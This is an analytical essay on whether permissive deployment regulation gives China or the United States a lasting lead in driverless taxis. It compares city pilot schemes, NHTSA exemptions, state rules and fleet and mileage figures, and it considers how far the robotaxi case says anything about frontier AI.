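# Does permissive deployment regulation create a lasting advantage in AI capability and safety?

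## The argument that deployment experience becomes a lasting lead

Permissive deployment regulation lets companies put AI systems into public use without meeting many conditions first. Some scholars, journalists and officials think it helps a country gather deployment experience early, meaning data from the field, knowledge of what goes wrong, and skill in running the service. They think this experience then grows into a technical lead that latecomers cannot close. Most of the evidence comes from driverless taxis, which China and the United States deploy under different rules.

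Governments care because they think they are in a race. In April 2025 the US Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, announced a new federal framework for automated vehicles and spoke of "an innovation race with China". *Paving the Way for Autonomous Vehicles* (Loyola, 2025), a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, took up the remark and compared driverless cars with Ford's Model T, which Loyola credits with helping to make America a superpower. Chinese leaders believe that real dominance in AI will come from machines that act on their own in the physical world, according to *Embodied AI* (Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Analysts at JPMorganChase describe the two countries as making different bets, with the United States investing in the most advanced models and hardware and China increasingly in deployment at scale. China has made the better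 bet if deployment experience compounds, but if it doesn't, a government that relaxes its safety rules for the sake of the race accepts extra accidents and gets little in return.

### Robotaxis and where they drive

*A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) defines a robotaxi roughly as a self-driving car that a company runs as a ride-hailing service. The engineering body SAE sorts driving automation into six levels, 0 to 5, that differ mainly in what the human still has to do. At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must always watch the road. Tesla's Autopilot is an example, and *The secret fuel powering China's self-driving cars* (The Economist, 2025) reports that more than half the new cars sold in China are now Level 2. A Level 3 driver may read email but must be able to take over quickly when the car hands back control. A Level 4 car needs no human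 within set limits. Level 5 has no such limits, and in 2025 Loyola thought it was at least a decade away.

Robotaxis are Level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves only within an operating area, meaning the places, speeds and weather that engineers designed them for and regulators allow. Companies expand these areas gradually. In the first week of November 2026, Waymo, the American market leader, added about 250 square miles across five regions, according to 网易科技's *自动驾驶，还没有赢家* ("Self-driving has no winner yet", 2026). Conditions also differ between operating areas. In the Chinese city of Wuxi, the authorities have connected traffic lights at 1,723 crossroads to a network that helps the cars, according to The Economist's *Why China is pulling ahead in the robotaxi race* (2025). Critics therefore call China's pilot zones artificial. ChinaTalk's newsletter article *Is China Cooking Waymo?* rejects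 that criticism, because Waymo cannot drive everywhere in its cities either and the cars in Wuhan now share the road with cyclists, scooters and jaywalkers. A system may still learn much less from a mile in one operating area than from a mile in another, which is a reason to treat every national mileage total with caution.

Six companies matter most. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carries paying passengers in 15 cities and sells more than 500,000 rides a week. Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* reported a mid-2026 ranking by the research firm Autnmy AI that put Waymo first, followed by three Chinese companies, Apollo Go (owned by the search company Baidu), Pony.ai and WeRide, in that order. Tesla came fifth, with Amazon's Zoox further back. Autnmy AI gave 70% of the weight to driverless operation, scale and revenue, so the ranking measures who has built a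 business and is weak evidence of whose car drives best. Since then, Tesla has put the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, into service in Austin in September and entered Miami in November.

### The five premises

Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Looser rules produce more deployment.
2. More deployment makes systems more capable.
3. More deployment also makes them safer.
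4. The lead that results lasts, meaning that it does not shrink once the follower is allowed to deploy too.
5. The same holds for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

Supporters usually describe the first two as a loop, which they call a "flywheel". An article on Shenzhen Government Online, the city's official site, calls deployment a "learning engine" in which use generates data, data improves performance, and better performance speeds up wider use.

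The loop alone does not establish premise 4. Suppose two countries both double their driverless mileage every year, and one started two years earlier. The early starter always has four times the other's mileage, so the gap in miles keeps widening. But if each extra mile improves the cars less than the one before, the gap in how well they drive can still close. Premise 4 therefore depends on the shape of the learning curve and on how much technology passes from one country to the other. A good deal already does. ChinaTalk points out that Waymo uses Chinese-made Zeekr vehicles and that Chinese robotaxis run on Nvidia chips.

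One of premises 2 and 3 can also hold without the other. A company may learn to drive in more places, at higher speeds and in worse weather without reducing its crashes per mile, because it uses each improvement to expand into a harder operating area.

### Who makes the argument

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank that studies technology competition with China, makes the first part of the argument in a 2026 scorecard. It describes a "critical adoption gap" in which the United States has the better technology but too little industrial capacity and regulatory support to use it. SCSP says Chinese rules allow tests at a larger scale, while a patchwork of state policies, with no national framework, holds American companies back. As a result, it argues, China has a definite lead in deploying and adopting driverless vehicles.

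SCSP's own scoring puts China ahead in every category except innovation leadership, where the United States keeps an edge. This fits poorly with the rest of the argument, because if more deployment makes systems more capable, the country with more deployment should by now be ahead on technology, or at least closing in. The effect may take years to appear, but in that case the scorecard is so far evidence only for premise 1. The lead in mileage has also shifted from the United States to China. Around 2019, Waymo alone had driven more miles than all Chinese self-driving cars together, according to an Economist article of the time, *Chinese firms are taking a different route to driverless cars*. SCSP now counts about 1.4 Chinese miles for every American one.

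China's national traffic law still assumes a human driver, according to The Economist's *The secret fuel powering China's self-driving cars*. Cities fill the gap with pilot schemes, and more than 50 have written their own policies on matters such as accident liability, testing and subsidies. Officials in Beijing watch the results before they fix national rules. Zheng Lin, a law professor at Dalian Maritime University, told the magazine that this leaves "more room for trial and error", and a Volkswagen spokesperson called the model "test first, regulate later". Yu, Zhu and Zheng (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Regulation in Beijing*, give a legal reason for the same sequence, which is that conditions are not yet ripe for a national law. On this account, regulators gain deployment experience along with engineers, and a country that waits has to write its rules without it.

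That same month, The Economist's editorial *Unleash the robotaxi revolution* (2025) urged Western regulators to follow China and make pilots easier. Its opening figures fit that advice badly, because California is not known for light regulation. In the second quarter of 2025, Waymo gave 2.2 million rides in California alone, five times as many as a year earlier, while Baidu gave 2.2 million across 16 mostly Chinese cities, twice its total a year earlier.

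Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, offers the most developed version. She calls law the "sixth layer" of China's AI industry, an idea she and Alex Yang, a professor of management science and operations, explained on the Sinica podcast episode *The Platform State*. In June 2026 she argued that Baidu overtook Waymo in mileage, despite starting six years later, because Chinese pilots gave it much broader permission to test, according to 钛媒体's *USC教授张湖月* (2026), a Chinese news report. She also said that China's limits on sending car data abroad hamper Tesla's efforts to train its driving software there and give Xiaomi and other local companies what the report calls a data moat. Such a moat can preserve a lead by shutting the follower out, but it is no evidence for premise 4, which concerns what happens after the follower gets in.

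In support of premise 5, Yang and Zhang (2026) warn that America could build the most advanced models and still lose if the value of AI comes from cheap deployment and from learning across whole industries. Liu Jing, a professor of accounting and finance, and two co-authors write in 财新网's *监管如何影响AI发展* (2026), or "How regulation affects AI development", that the initiative in the next round of AI competition will probably go to whoever first builds an orderly system of trial and error with the basic risks under control. But Zhang also holds that AI in the physical world depends heavily on legal infrastructure and that generative AI, the kind that writes text and code, is very different. A chatbot, unlike a robotaxi, does not need a city's permission to operate there. If she is right, the robotaxi case may be rather weak evidence about frontier models.

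### The case for stricter rules

The main objection is that an accident under loose rules can delay a whole industry by an unpredictable amount, while advance approval, the permission a developer must get before testing or deploying, delays a product by a roughly predictable amount. In a hypothetical case, one country's approval process takes a year, and a second country skips approval but runs a 50% risk of a crash that brings an 18-month freeze. The second country loses nine months on average and still comes out ahead. If the freeze lasted 30 months, it would lose 15 months on average and fall behind. The outcome depends on how often serious accidents happen and how severely officials react.

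China's recent record gives the objection some support. In March 2025 a Xiaomi car on driver assistance crashed in Anhui province and killed three people. Although the car was Level 2, public anger over the crash seems to have made regulators more cautious about driverless vehicles as well, according to ChinaTalk. Later, Apollo Go cars froze in the streets of Wuhan, and the central government suspended new permits for all companies nationwide, according to AllMind's *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*. Even before these cases, Zhai (2025), in *Policy Cooling Period Ends as Robotaxis Set for Public Testing*, described the "green light" coming back on after a pause, with new regulations in Wuhan and Beijing. China's permissiveness comes and goes, so a company cannot plan a fleet around it.

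Strict rules may also build the public trust that robotaxi companies need to attract passengers, but the evidence is hard to interpret. Surveys that ChinaTalk collected put acceptance of driverless cars at roughly 50 to 80% in China and 25 to 40% in the United States, so the public seems more trusting in the country where The Economist finds the rules more relaxed. However, The Economist also lists censorship of accident news among the causes of China's progress, and trust that depends on censorship may not survive a widely publicized crash.

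In February 2025 Chinese officials began to require more testing and an approval before carmakers send software updates to cars already on the road, partly to push them to get the technology right before the first sale. Strict rules also cost money. Chinese robotaxis cost about 2.1 yuan per kilometre to run, against Tesla's estimate of 0.8 for the Cybercab, according to 虎嗅's *特斯拉赌数据，中国赌标准* ("Tesla bets on data, China bets on standards", 2026). Part of the difference comes from the laser sensors and backup systems that Chinese rules require. The Cybercab relies on cameras and could not meet those rules.

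Zhang has also argued part of the opposing case. In *Let a Thousand AI Regimes Bloom* (2025), she praised America's mix of state rules and court review because it allows local experiments and copes better with fast change, and she called the Chinese system more volatile. SCSP critically describes the same American mix as a "patchwork". China's 50-odd city policies are also a patchwork, but The Economist counts them as a strength.

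### What "permissive" and "advantage" mean

Much of this disagreement comes from different meanings of "permissive". Loyola thinks China's rules favour driverless cars more than America's do. The Chinese article on the Cybercab complains of the reverse, because Texas let Tesla certify its own car while China still requires a steering wheel in every production vehicle. Both can be right, because rules can be permissive in three separate ways.

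*Easy entry* means that a company can start testing or carrying passengers with little advance approval. The United States often has looser entry rules, and may loosen them further. Huang (2026) reported in *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard* that federal regulators were considering dropping the steering-wheel requirement while China moved a mandatory safety standard for Levels 3 and 4 towards approval.

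*Easy growth* means that a company already on the road can add cars and expand its operating area without much trouble. How easy this is varies by city and year. In late 2025, no company had permission to cover an entire Chinese city. Since July 2026, Shenzhen's revised rules have opened the way to city-wide service, according to Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026). Waymo spends heavily on separate agreements with each American city.

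*Mild consequences* means that a company faces few recalls, suspensions, investigations or lawsuits after harm or a defect. Together, these make up after-the-fact enforcement. Jeremy Carlson of S&P Global Mobility said in an interview on Self Driving Cars 360 that the approach in China is "ask for permission, then forgiveness", while in the United States it is "do what you like and be prepared for the consequences". The Economist similarly wrote in *The secret fuel powering China's self-driving cars* that American carmakers run a higher risk of expensive lawsuits, protests and government investigations than their Chinese rivals. The Wuhan freeze complicates Carlson's description of China, since a nationwide halt to permits is not a very forgiving response.

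"Advantage" can mean better technology, a larger market or safer systems, and a country can lead in one and trail in another. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese companies have deals to deploy in more than thirteen foreign countries and American companies in two, yet investors valued Waymo at over $110 billion, Pony.ai at about $7 billion and WeRide at about $3 billion. Lin, Dong and Tang (2025), in *How Urban Planning and Governance Reshape Future Mobility*, compared Waymo in San Francisco with Apollo Go in Wuhan. They attributed Apollo Go's faster growth and wider coverage mainly to government policy, infrastructure and business models. Their findings suggest that a country could hold a wide lead in fleet size and coverage with cars that drive no better than its rival's. Safety is harder to rank because companies disclose so unevenly.

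## How China and the United States permit driverless vehicles

China requires companies to get more permission in advance for driverless taxis than many American states do. In China, a city government must approve a company's first test on a public road, and must give further approval before the company removes the safety driver and before it charges fares. In Arizona or Texas, the company can start with an ordinary car, the manufacturer's own certificate that the car meets federal standards, and a statement to the state. This counts against premise 1, because supporters of the argument usually name China as the country with the looser rules.

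### From test plate to fares in a Chinese city

China has no national law for driverless cars, so its cities base their pilot schemes on road-test rules that the central ministries set in 2021. The draft *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则* ("Detailed rules for road tests, demonstration use and demonstration operation") from the Xiamen Bureau of Industry and Information Technology (2026) is a fairly ordinary example. In a road test, the company tests self-driving on streets that the city has picked. In demonstration use, the car carries people or goods on a trial basis, and in demonstration operation it does so as a business. The industry bureau coordinates the process and checks the vehicle model against the ministry's list. The transport bureau supervises demonstration operation, and the traffic police issue temporary plates and handle accidents. Because every test car needs a plate, officials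 can limit the size of a fleet without writing a cap into the rules.

Officials look most closely at the step where the safety driver is removed. Under a 2023 Shanghai testing scheme, a company may apply to test an empty car only after tests with a driver on board. It must then show that the car can detect its own failures, respond to them safely and reach a minimal-risk condition, usually a controlled stop in a safe place. Shanghai's newest draft measures keep the usual stages, add full commercial operation after them, and bring in outside laboratories for the testing.

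The final version has applied since 30 October 2026, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide that its compiler built with language models and checked with experts in China. To run a commercial service, a company must meet conditions on the vehicle model's market access, on registration and on its own standing as a transport operator. It must employ one remote safety officer for every car on the road, or at least one for every three if the city agrees. It must also send someone to a stranded driverless car within 15 minutes.

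Other places copy the structure and change the details. Jiangmen, in Guangdong province, also requires at least one officer for every three cars, and companies there must gain a minimum amount of testing and demonstration experience before charging fares. Chongqing has had its own local law since 1 November 2026, with provisions for testing on mountain roads. Some revisions tighten the rules, as in October, when the city of Jining deleted a clause that had allowed for exploratory tests of driverless delivery and vending vehicles outside the normal plate system.

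Shenzhen and Beijing went further than most cities and passed local laws early. Shenzhen could do so in 2022 because it is a special economic zone, whose legislature may adapt national law within its borders. Its regulation allowed registered cars at Level 3 and above on its roads. If a car with no driver causes a crash, the owner or manager pays and can then claim against the manufacturer for a defect.

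Beijing's regulation has applied since April 2025, also from Level 3 upwards. Before that, the city relied on policy documents rather than legislation. It wrote the country's first road-test rules in 2017, gave Baidu its first test permits soon afterwards, and after 2021 let companies charge fares in a special policy zone. Yu and colleagues, who worked from the 2024 draft of the regulation, identify market access, insurance and accident liability as the hard questions that the older documents left open. Baidu and Huawei funded part of their research, which is a reason to give somewhat less weight to their praise for Beijing's approach.

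The officials who issue these permits often want the cars on the road. Shanghai's action plan of January 2026 sets targets for 2027 of 2,000 square kilometres of open area, more than 5,000 kilometres of road and over six million passengers. Yu and colleagues describe cities as competing with one another through their rules. The officials who check a company against a long list of requirements may therefore have deployment targets of their own to meet. But a city can also reduce its support because of problems that safety tests don't address, such as lost income for drivers. The Wire China reported in early 2026 that Wuhan taxi drivers protested in 2024 after Baidu priced its rides below theirs, and that the city government then cut back its support, which slowed the expansion of Baidu's Apollo Go service.

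### The ministries' pilot for Level 3 and Level 4

A carmaker that wants to mass-produce a Level 3 or Level 4 model, rather than run a test fleet under city permits, must apply to the central government. Four ministries opened a pilot for this in November 2023. The carmaker and the future operator apply together, and the model must gain market access before any car may use the road, according to lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun (2023). Cities then add their own rules. Six municipal agencies issued Chongqing's implementing measure in December 2023, and it cites twelve laws, regulations and notices.

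The ministries' implementation guide (2023) requires a company to start with simulation, covering normal, dangerous and rare situations, and to compare the simulated results with real ones to prove that the simulator is credible. The car must then pass track tests before it goes on public roads, where the company has to test it on every type of road it claims the car can handle. The company may not change the self-driving software or hardware during the tests, so a fix halfway through probably means repeating some of them. A technical body attached to the police assesses whether the car follows traffic law.

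The operator must be a Chinese legal entity with premises in the city. It must monitor every car live and ensure that the self-driving function switches on only inside the approved area. Each car needs at least 5 million yuan (about $700,000) of accident cover on top of compulsory insurance. A trained safety officer with three years' driving experience and a clean record must sit in the driver's seat, even in a Level 4 car. The safety officer requirement makes the pilot nearly useless for a robotaxi business, which has to remove the driver to save money. Apollo Go and its rivals have grown under city permits instead.

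Entry by this route has been slow. According to Yu and colleagues, the ministries chose nine companies in June 2024. Cheng (2026) reported in *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* that they gave conditional approval to two models, both Level 3, in 2025. Under the guide, a company loses its place in the pilot if its system bears the main responsibility for a crash that kills one person or seriously injures three. After two crashes in which the system bears at least half the blame, the city may halt every car with the same software version.

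In China, the insurer pays first after a crash, up to the policy limit. If the self-driving car's side owes more, the operator pays the rest, and can then recover money from the carmaker, software developer or safety officer if one of them was at fault. A victim can also sue the manufacturer or seller over a defect. The Supreme People's Court confirmed this for automated cars in September 2026, in guidance on AI disputes.

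### Software updates, recorders and the 2026 standard

For premise 2, the rule on updates may matter more than any of the entry tests. A fleet improves with experience only when engineers use its driving data to improve the software and send the new version to the cars. In the ministries' pilot, a carmaker must get approval from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology for every update to the self-driving function, and the operator may then decline to install it. The 2025 rules on updates for ordinary cars had already moved toward requiring approval. Since July 2026, a mandatory standard on software updates has applied to carmakers that seek approval for new vehicle types. No American regulator requires approval before an ordinary update, so an American company can use what it learns sooner.

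Since January 2026, a mandatory Chinese standard has also required a recorder that stores what the automated system was doing. In the pilot, the recorder must log each time the system switches on or off, prompts a human to take over, fails seriously or comes close to a collision. After a crash, the carmaker and operator have two hours to upload video covering at least the 15 seconds before impact and the 5 seconds after, and three working days to send the police a report. If either withholds data without good reason, it bears responsibility for the accident. The information goes to local platforms, ministries and the police, and the guide does not require anyone to publish it. Chinese officials can therefore learn much more from a crash than outside researchers or rival companies can.

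On 30 July 2026 China issued its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. It replaces a recommended standard from 2024 and covers remote assistance as well as the driving itself (TechNode, *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public*, 2026). Systems must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver. Manufacturers must keep a safety file throughout the product's life, which inspectors review and then confirm with tests. Carmakers must run simulation, track and road tests during development, and a Level 3 car must detect whether its driver is ready to take over (People's Daily Online, *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems*, 2026).

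SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* describes the standard as a legally binding minimum for market access. A mandatory standard for Level 2, whose requirements include data recording, will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). Within six months, China will have imposed binding national rules on vehicles ranging from the assisted cars that most buyers now choose to robotaxis.

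On 25 August 2026, China's national legislature gave a first reading to a revision of the traffic law. Nine of the draft's 170 articles cover automated vehicles. An automated model would have to pass a test of whether it obeys traffic rules before a manufacturer could sell or import it. Once a car was registered, its self-driving function could be used wherever the conditions it was designed for are met. If the car broke a traffic rule while driving itself, the manufacturer or importer would be responsible, unless it could prove that the automated function did not contribute to the violation.

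Under this draft, a company would face a harder national test for each model. Once a model passed, the company's expansion would probably depend less on a city's willingness to open one district after another, though taxi services would still need transport licences. The public comment period ended on 26 September, and the legislature has not yet passed the bill.

### Self-certification and the cars that need an exemption

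In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes federal safety standards for cars, and manufacturers certify that their own models meet them. NHTSA does not approve models before sale, but it can investigate them afterwards and press for a recall. Its standards cover hardware such as brakes, mirrors and lights, and none yet measures how well software drives. Waymo's cars keep their steering wheels and pedals, so the company has never needed federal permission to run them without a driver.

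Several standards assume a human driver, so a car without manual controls that breaks them needs a temporary exemption. In August 2025 Zoox, whose vehicle has no steering wheel, became the first American company to receive a demonstration exemption, which it used to give free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco. On 30 July 2026 NHTSA let it charge for rides for two years. That was the first commercial exemption for a driverless car, according to Reason's *The Trump Administration Just Named a Front-Runner in the Robotaxi Race* (2026). Cyclists, road safety organizations and disability groups had supported the application, and transport unions had opposed it. Zoox still needs state and local approval before it can charge for rides in a given city.

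Reporters disagree about the size of the exemption's fleet limit. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) gives 2,500 vehicles over two years, while Reason gives 2,500 a year. Reason's figure fits the federal statute, which counts exempted vehicles over any twelve-month period. Amazon hopes eventually to build as many as 10,000 Zoox vehicles a year, four times that limit. No comparable federal limit applies to robotaxis with steering wheels, so the rule slows companies that redesign the car but not Waymo.

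In June 2026, Tesla had not applied for an exemption for the Cybercab (Hawkins, 2026, *After 3,900 Waymo Recalls, The US Suggests Removing Brake Requirements For Robotaxis*). In September it put the car into service in Austin without one, and NHTSA soon opened an investigation, according to Techdirt's *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (2026). Techdirt is openly hostile to Elon Musk, but it also quotes Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, who saw the investigation as a sign that the agency is "super frustrated with Tesla". Tesla could carry passengers before the investigators reached a decision, whereas a Chinese company would have needed a city's approval before the first ride.

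NHTSA is rewriting the standards so that fewer cars will need exemptions. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive. These vehicles would still have to meet braking performance requirements, and the proposal would also change the test procedures and warning lights. The rule was still pending at the end of July. The agency told Reason that it also plans to remove mandates for gear shifters, windscreen wipers and defrosters in such cars, and to update the rules on mirrors and displays. Jonathan Morrison, who runs NHTSA, pointed out in an interview that federal standards do not require a steering wheel, although some refer to one indirectly.

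### California, Arizona and Texas

U.S. federal rules cover the vehicle, and the states decide who may operate it on their roads. California shows how demanding a state can be. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulates the vehicles, while the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates passenger service. The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. The CPUC has its own pilot and deployment permits, and a company may charge passengers only at the deployment stage. Waymo received the DMV's permit to test without a safety driver in October 2018. In August 2023, the CPUC allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

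In between, Waymo had to show the DMV $5 million of insurance or its equivalent, train its test drivers, write a plan for dealing with police and firefighters, and report how often its safety drivers took over. The CPUC required a passenger safety plan and regular data on trips. Neither agency set the number of cars, but the DMV's permit defines the operating area, and Waymo must go back to the DMV to expand it.

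California's system resembles Shanghai's. In both places, companies move through stages and must meet more requirements before they can remove the driver or charge passengers, and the work is split between a vehicle agency and a transport agency. The main difference is which level of government decides. San Francisco officials objected to the 2023 decision but could not stop it because the state held the power. In China, the city government runs the permit process, and it usually also has an industry to promote.

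Arizona required far less. Under an order the governor signed in March 2018, a company that wanted to run driverless cars had to state in writing that they met federal standards or had an exemption, could obey traffic law and could stop safely if the system failed. It also had to give the police instructions for dealing with the cars. To charge fares, Waymo used an ordinary ride-hailing permit. It started running driverless cars near Phoenix in late 2017 and opened driverless rides to the general public there in October 2020, almost three years before it could do the same across San Francisco. The rules probably explain only part of that gap, since San Francisco is also harder to drive in than the Phoenix suburbs, which have wide, dry streets.

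Texas went further still in 2017, requiring no permit and barring its cities from making their own rules. A driverless car was legal if it could follow traffic law, met federal standards, and had a recording device and insurance. A 2025 law tightened this by requiring companies to get authorization from the state's motor vehicle department before running a commercial driverless service. To get it, a company makes declarations about its cars and files a plan for emergency services, but it does not have to pass a state driving test. The department can suspend or restrict the authorization if the cars endanger the public.

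In all three states, an injured person can sue under ordinary state law, and a jury may decide how much the company pays. No federal statute assigns the driver's legal duties for a driverless car.

Some American cities want stricter rules. In November 2026 a member of the District of Columbia's council revised a bill to allow no more than 200 vehicles per operator (Rogers 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*). The bill would also let the city limit how many cars one remote operator may handle, as Shanghai and Jiangmen already do.

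### The federal bills and the planned driving standard

Congress has been trying to replace these state rules with national ones. The SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390) would set safety standards, override state laws on automated vehicles and allow cars without manual controls. A House subcommittee advanced it in February 2026, an early step toward passage, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Bloomberg Government called the bill bipartisan, but the vote was 12 to 11 and mostly along party lines, according to AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390*.

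AlgeriaTech also describes a separate draft that would raise the exemption cap from 2,500 vehicles a year to 90,000 and let an exemption last five years. This would matter a great deal to Zoox, because the new cap would be nine times Amazon's planned output.

Congress would most likely enact these ideas through the large transport bill that it has to renew every few years. Different committees write parts of the bill, according to ITS America's *Surface Transportation Reauthorization* (2026). The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act (H.R. 7389) covers passenger cars, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee's May 2026 text has sections on teaching consumers about automation and on getting more owners to respond to recalls. The BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870) covers trucks.

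The truck bill would require the manufacturer of a Level 4 truck to take on a human driver's duties while the system is driving, and would require the Transportation Department to cap the number of trucks per remote assistant, according to CCJ's *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks*. China's draft traffic law similarly makes the manufacturer responsible for violations, and Chinese cities already set the number of cars per officer.

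Trucking Dive (2026) reported that the sponsors wanted the truck bill to reach the president before the old law expired on 30 September. By mid-June the House Energy and Commerce Committee had passed part of its share of the package, including the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). At about the same time, another law firm, Covington, wrote in *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) that the path to a comprehensive federal framework "remains uncertain". Little seems to have changed since, because the District of Columbia's November bill includes a local fleet cap, which would make little sense if Congress had already overridden local rules.

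NHTSA has also begun work on the standard it lacks most, one for how automated vehicles drive. Morrison said in July that the agency would first ask the public and the industry to help define "behavioral competencies" for these vehicles, with tests to measure them. He hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA will fund a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for a national standard.

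Manufacturers would still certify their own cars, but against a test that covers driving. China's standard takes effect in July 2027, about a year and a half before Morrison's deadline, so China will probably have a binding national driving standard first. The two standards may end up fairly similar. The Chinese ministry says its standard covers the core requirements of a new United Nations regulation on automated driving, and in November 2026 China and the United States joined five other parties in asking for a mandate to develop that regulation further.

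### Is China the looser country?

China is stricter than the United States about letting driverless vehicles onto the road. Chinese officials must approve each stage of testing, and the national pilot requires more evidence than any American authority does. California's procedure is close to China's, and a car without standard controls needs federal permission unless its maker takes the same risk as Tesla. But a company with an ordinary car can avoid California and start in Phoenix or Austin. The two countries differ even more in how they regulate software changes.

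The claim is stronger on growth. An American company using conventional cars faces no national cap on vehicle numbers, and no state cap in Arizona or Texas. Chinese city governments open hundreds of square kilometres because they have promised to, connect the traffic lights and want the service to succeed. This is active state help rather than permissive regulation. It also depends on officials' attitudes, as the protests in Wuhan and the 2026 freeze on new permits showed. For a company planning its fleet several years ahead, a rule that also binds the regulator may be worth more than officials' support.

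The claim is probably strongest on consequences. Chinese operators know the order in which insurers and companies pay, while American carmakers run a greater risk of expensive lawsuits, according to The Economist. But the pilot's exit rule is harsh, since a single death can end a company's participation.

These differences are too uneven for one overall score, so the table gives a separate rating for each kind of rule as of December 2026, from 1 (strict) to 3 (loose). The ratings are judgements.

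| Rule | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | **1.** City approval for tests, empty cars and fares; ministry approval before a Level 3 or 4 model goes on sale | **3** in Arizona and Texas, where companies mostly make declarations; **1** in California, with two agencies and staged permits. Cars without standard controls need a federal exemption |
| Growth | **2.** No national fleet cap, but cities control the open area, the plates and the number of cars per remote officer | **2.** No federal cap for conventional cars; 2,500 a year for exempted ones; California approves each larger operating area |
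| Software changes | **1.** Ministry approval for self-driving updates in the national pilot; binding update standard for new vehicle types | **3.** No advance approval; regulators act if an update proves defective |
| Data disclosure | **1** towards officials, who receive crash video within two hours in the national pilot; **3** towards the public | **2.** Companies report crashes to the federal regulator, and California collects data on trips |
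| Liability | **2.** Insurer pays first, then the operator, who can recover from the carmaker; victims can also sue over defects | **1.** Ordinary injury law in each state, with juries and a higher risk of costly lawsuits |

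## Whether looser rules produced more driverless driving

Looser rules seem to put driverless cars on the road sooner, but they explain little about how many are operating a few years later. Waymo drives about two-thirds of its miles in California, where the rules are much stricter than in Arizona or Texas. The comparison between China and the United States is less clear, because China leads on some measures of driverless driving and trails on others, and its companies have advantages, above all cheap cars, that have little to do with permits.

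### The newest counts

Estimates from the start of 2026 put China ahead of the United States in driverless driving. China had about 4,100 robotaxis and the United States about 2,800. SCSP counted 149 million Chinese autonomous miles and 106 million American ones, and ChinaTalk estimated roughly 30 million Chinese rides and 20 million American ones. All of these figures are now out of date.

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, paying for some of them with $5 billion of new debt, according to DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026). Its cars drive about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

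Tesla has grown much faster from a much smaller base. It had 69 robotaxis on the Texas state register in June and 1,507 on 17 November, more than Waymo's 1,321, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), a Chinese report on the register. By the end of the month Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs alone, but riders had logged only 518 of them, according to Hale's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026). A company can register a car weeks before it carries anyone, and a video from mid-November showed more than 50 Cybercabs standing in a Dallas car park.

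Among the Chinese companies, Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and aims to have 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its unaudited quarterly results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). WeRide had more than 2,300 at the end of October, about 600 of them in the Middle East, according to its *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Apollo Go drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres (21 million miles) in the third quarter and had passed 390 million (242 million miles) in total by the end of October, according to 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026), a report on Baidu's results that gives no fleet size. Apollo Go's 30 cities include London, where it is still only testing.

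Which country is ahead now depends on what one counts:

| Measure | Chinese companies | American companies | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis, early 2026 | about 4,100 | about 2,800 | China |
| Robotaxis, autumn 2026 | about 5,100, plus Apollo Go's | about 5,800, including some 1,840 Teslas on the Texas register | Probably China |
| Miles to date, largest company | 242 million (Apollo Go) | over 200 million (Waymo) | China |
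| Miles in the latest quarter, largest company | 21 million (Apollo Go) | about 50 million (Waymo) | United States |
| Rides to date, early 2026 | 26 to 34 million | about 20 million | China |
| Rides to date, largest company | 17 million by late 2025 (Apollo Go) | 20 million by early 2026 (Waymo) | United States |
| Cities, largest company | 30, some only for tests (Apollo Go) | 15 (Waymo) | China |

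The second row depends on the size of Apollo Go's fleet. If its cars each drive about 135 miles a day, as Waymo's do, its mileage implies a fleet of roughly 1,700, which would give Chinese companies about 6,800 robotaxis in total. But that total includes 600 WeRide cars in the Middle East, which drive under other governments' regulations and so aren't evidence about the effect of China's rules. Without them, the Chinese lead is only a few hundred cars. Excluding the Cybercabs that nobody has yet seen carrying passengers would widen it again.

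The quarterly totals are also close. For China to match Waymo, Pony.ai and WeRide would have had to drive about 29 million miles between them, or around 60 miles a day for each car they now have. That is plausible, since WeRide's cars in China average 21 rides a day. But Waymo is closing the gap with Apollo Go's lifetime total by nearly 30 million miles a quarter, and at that rate will pass it in the first half of 2027.

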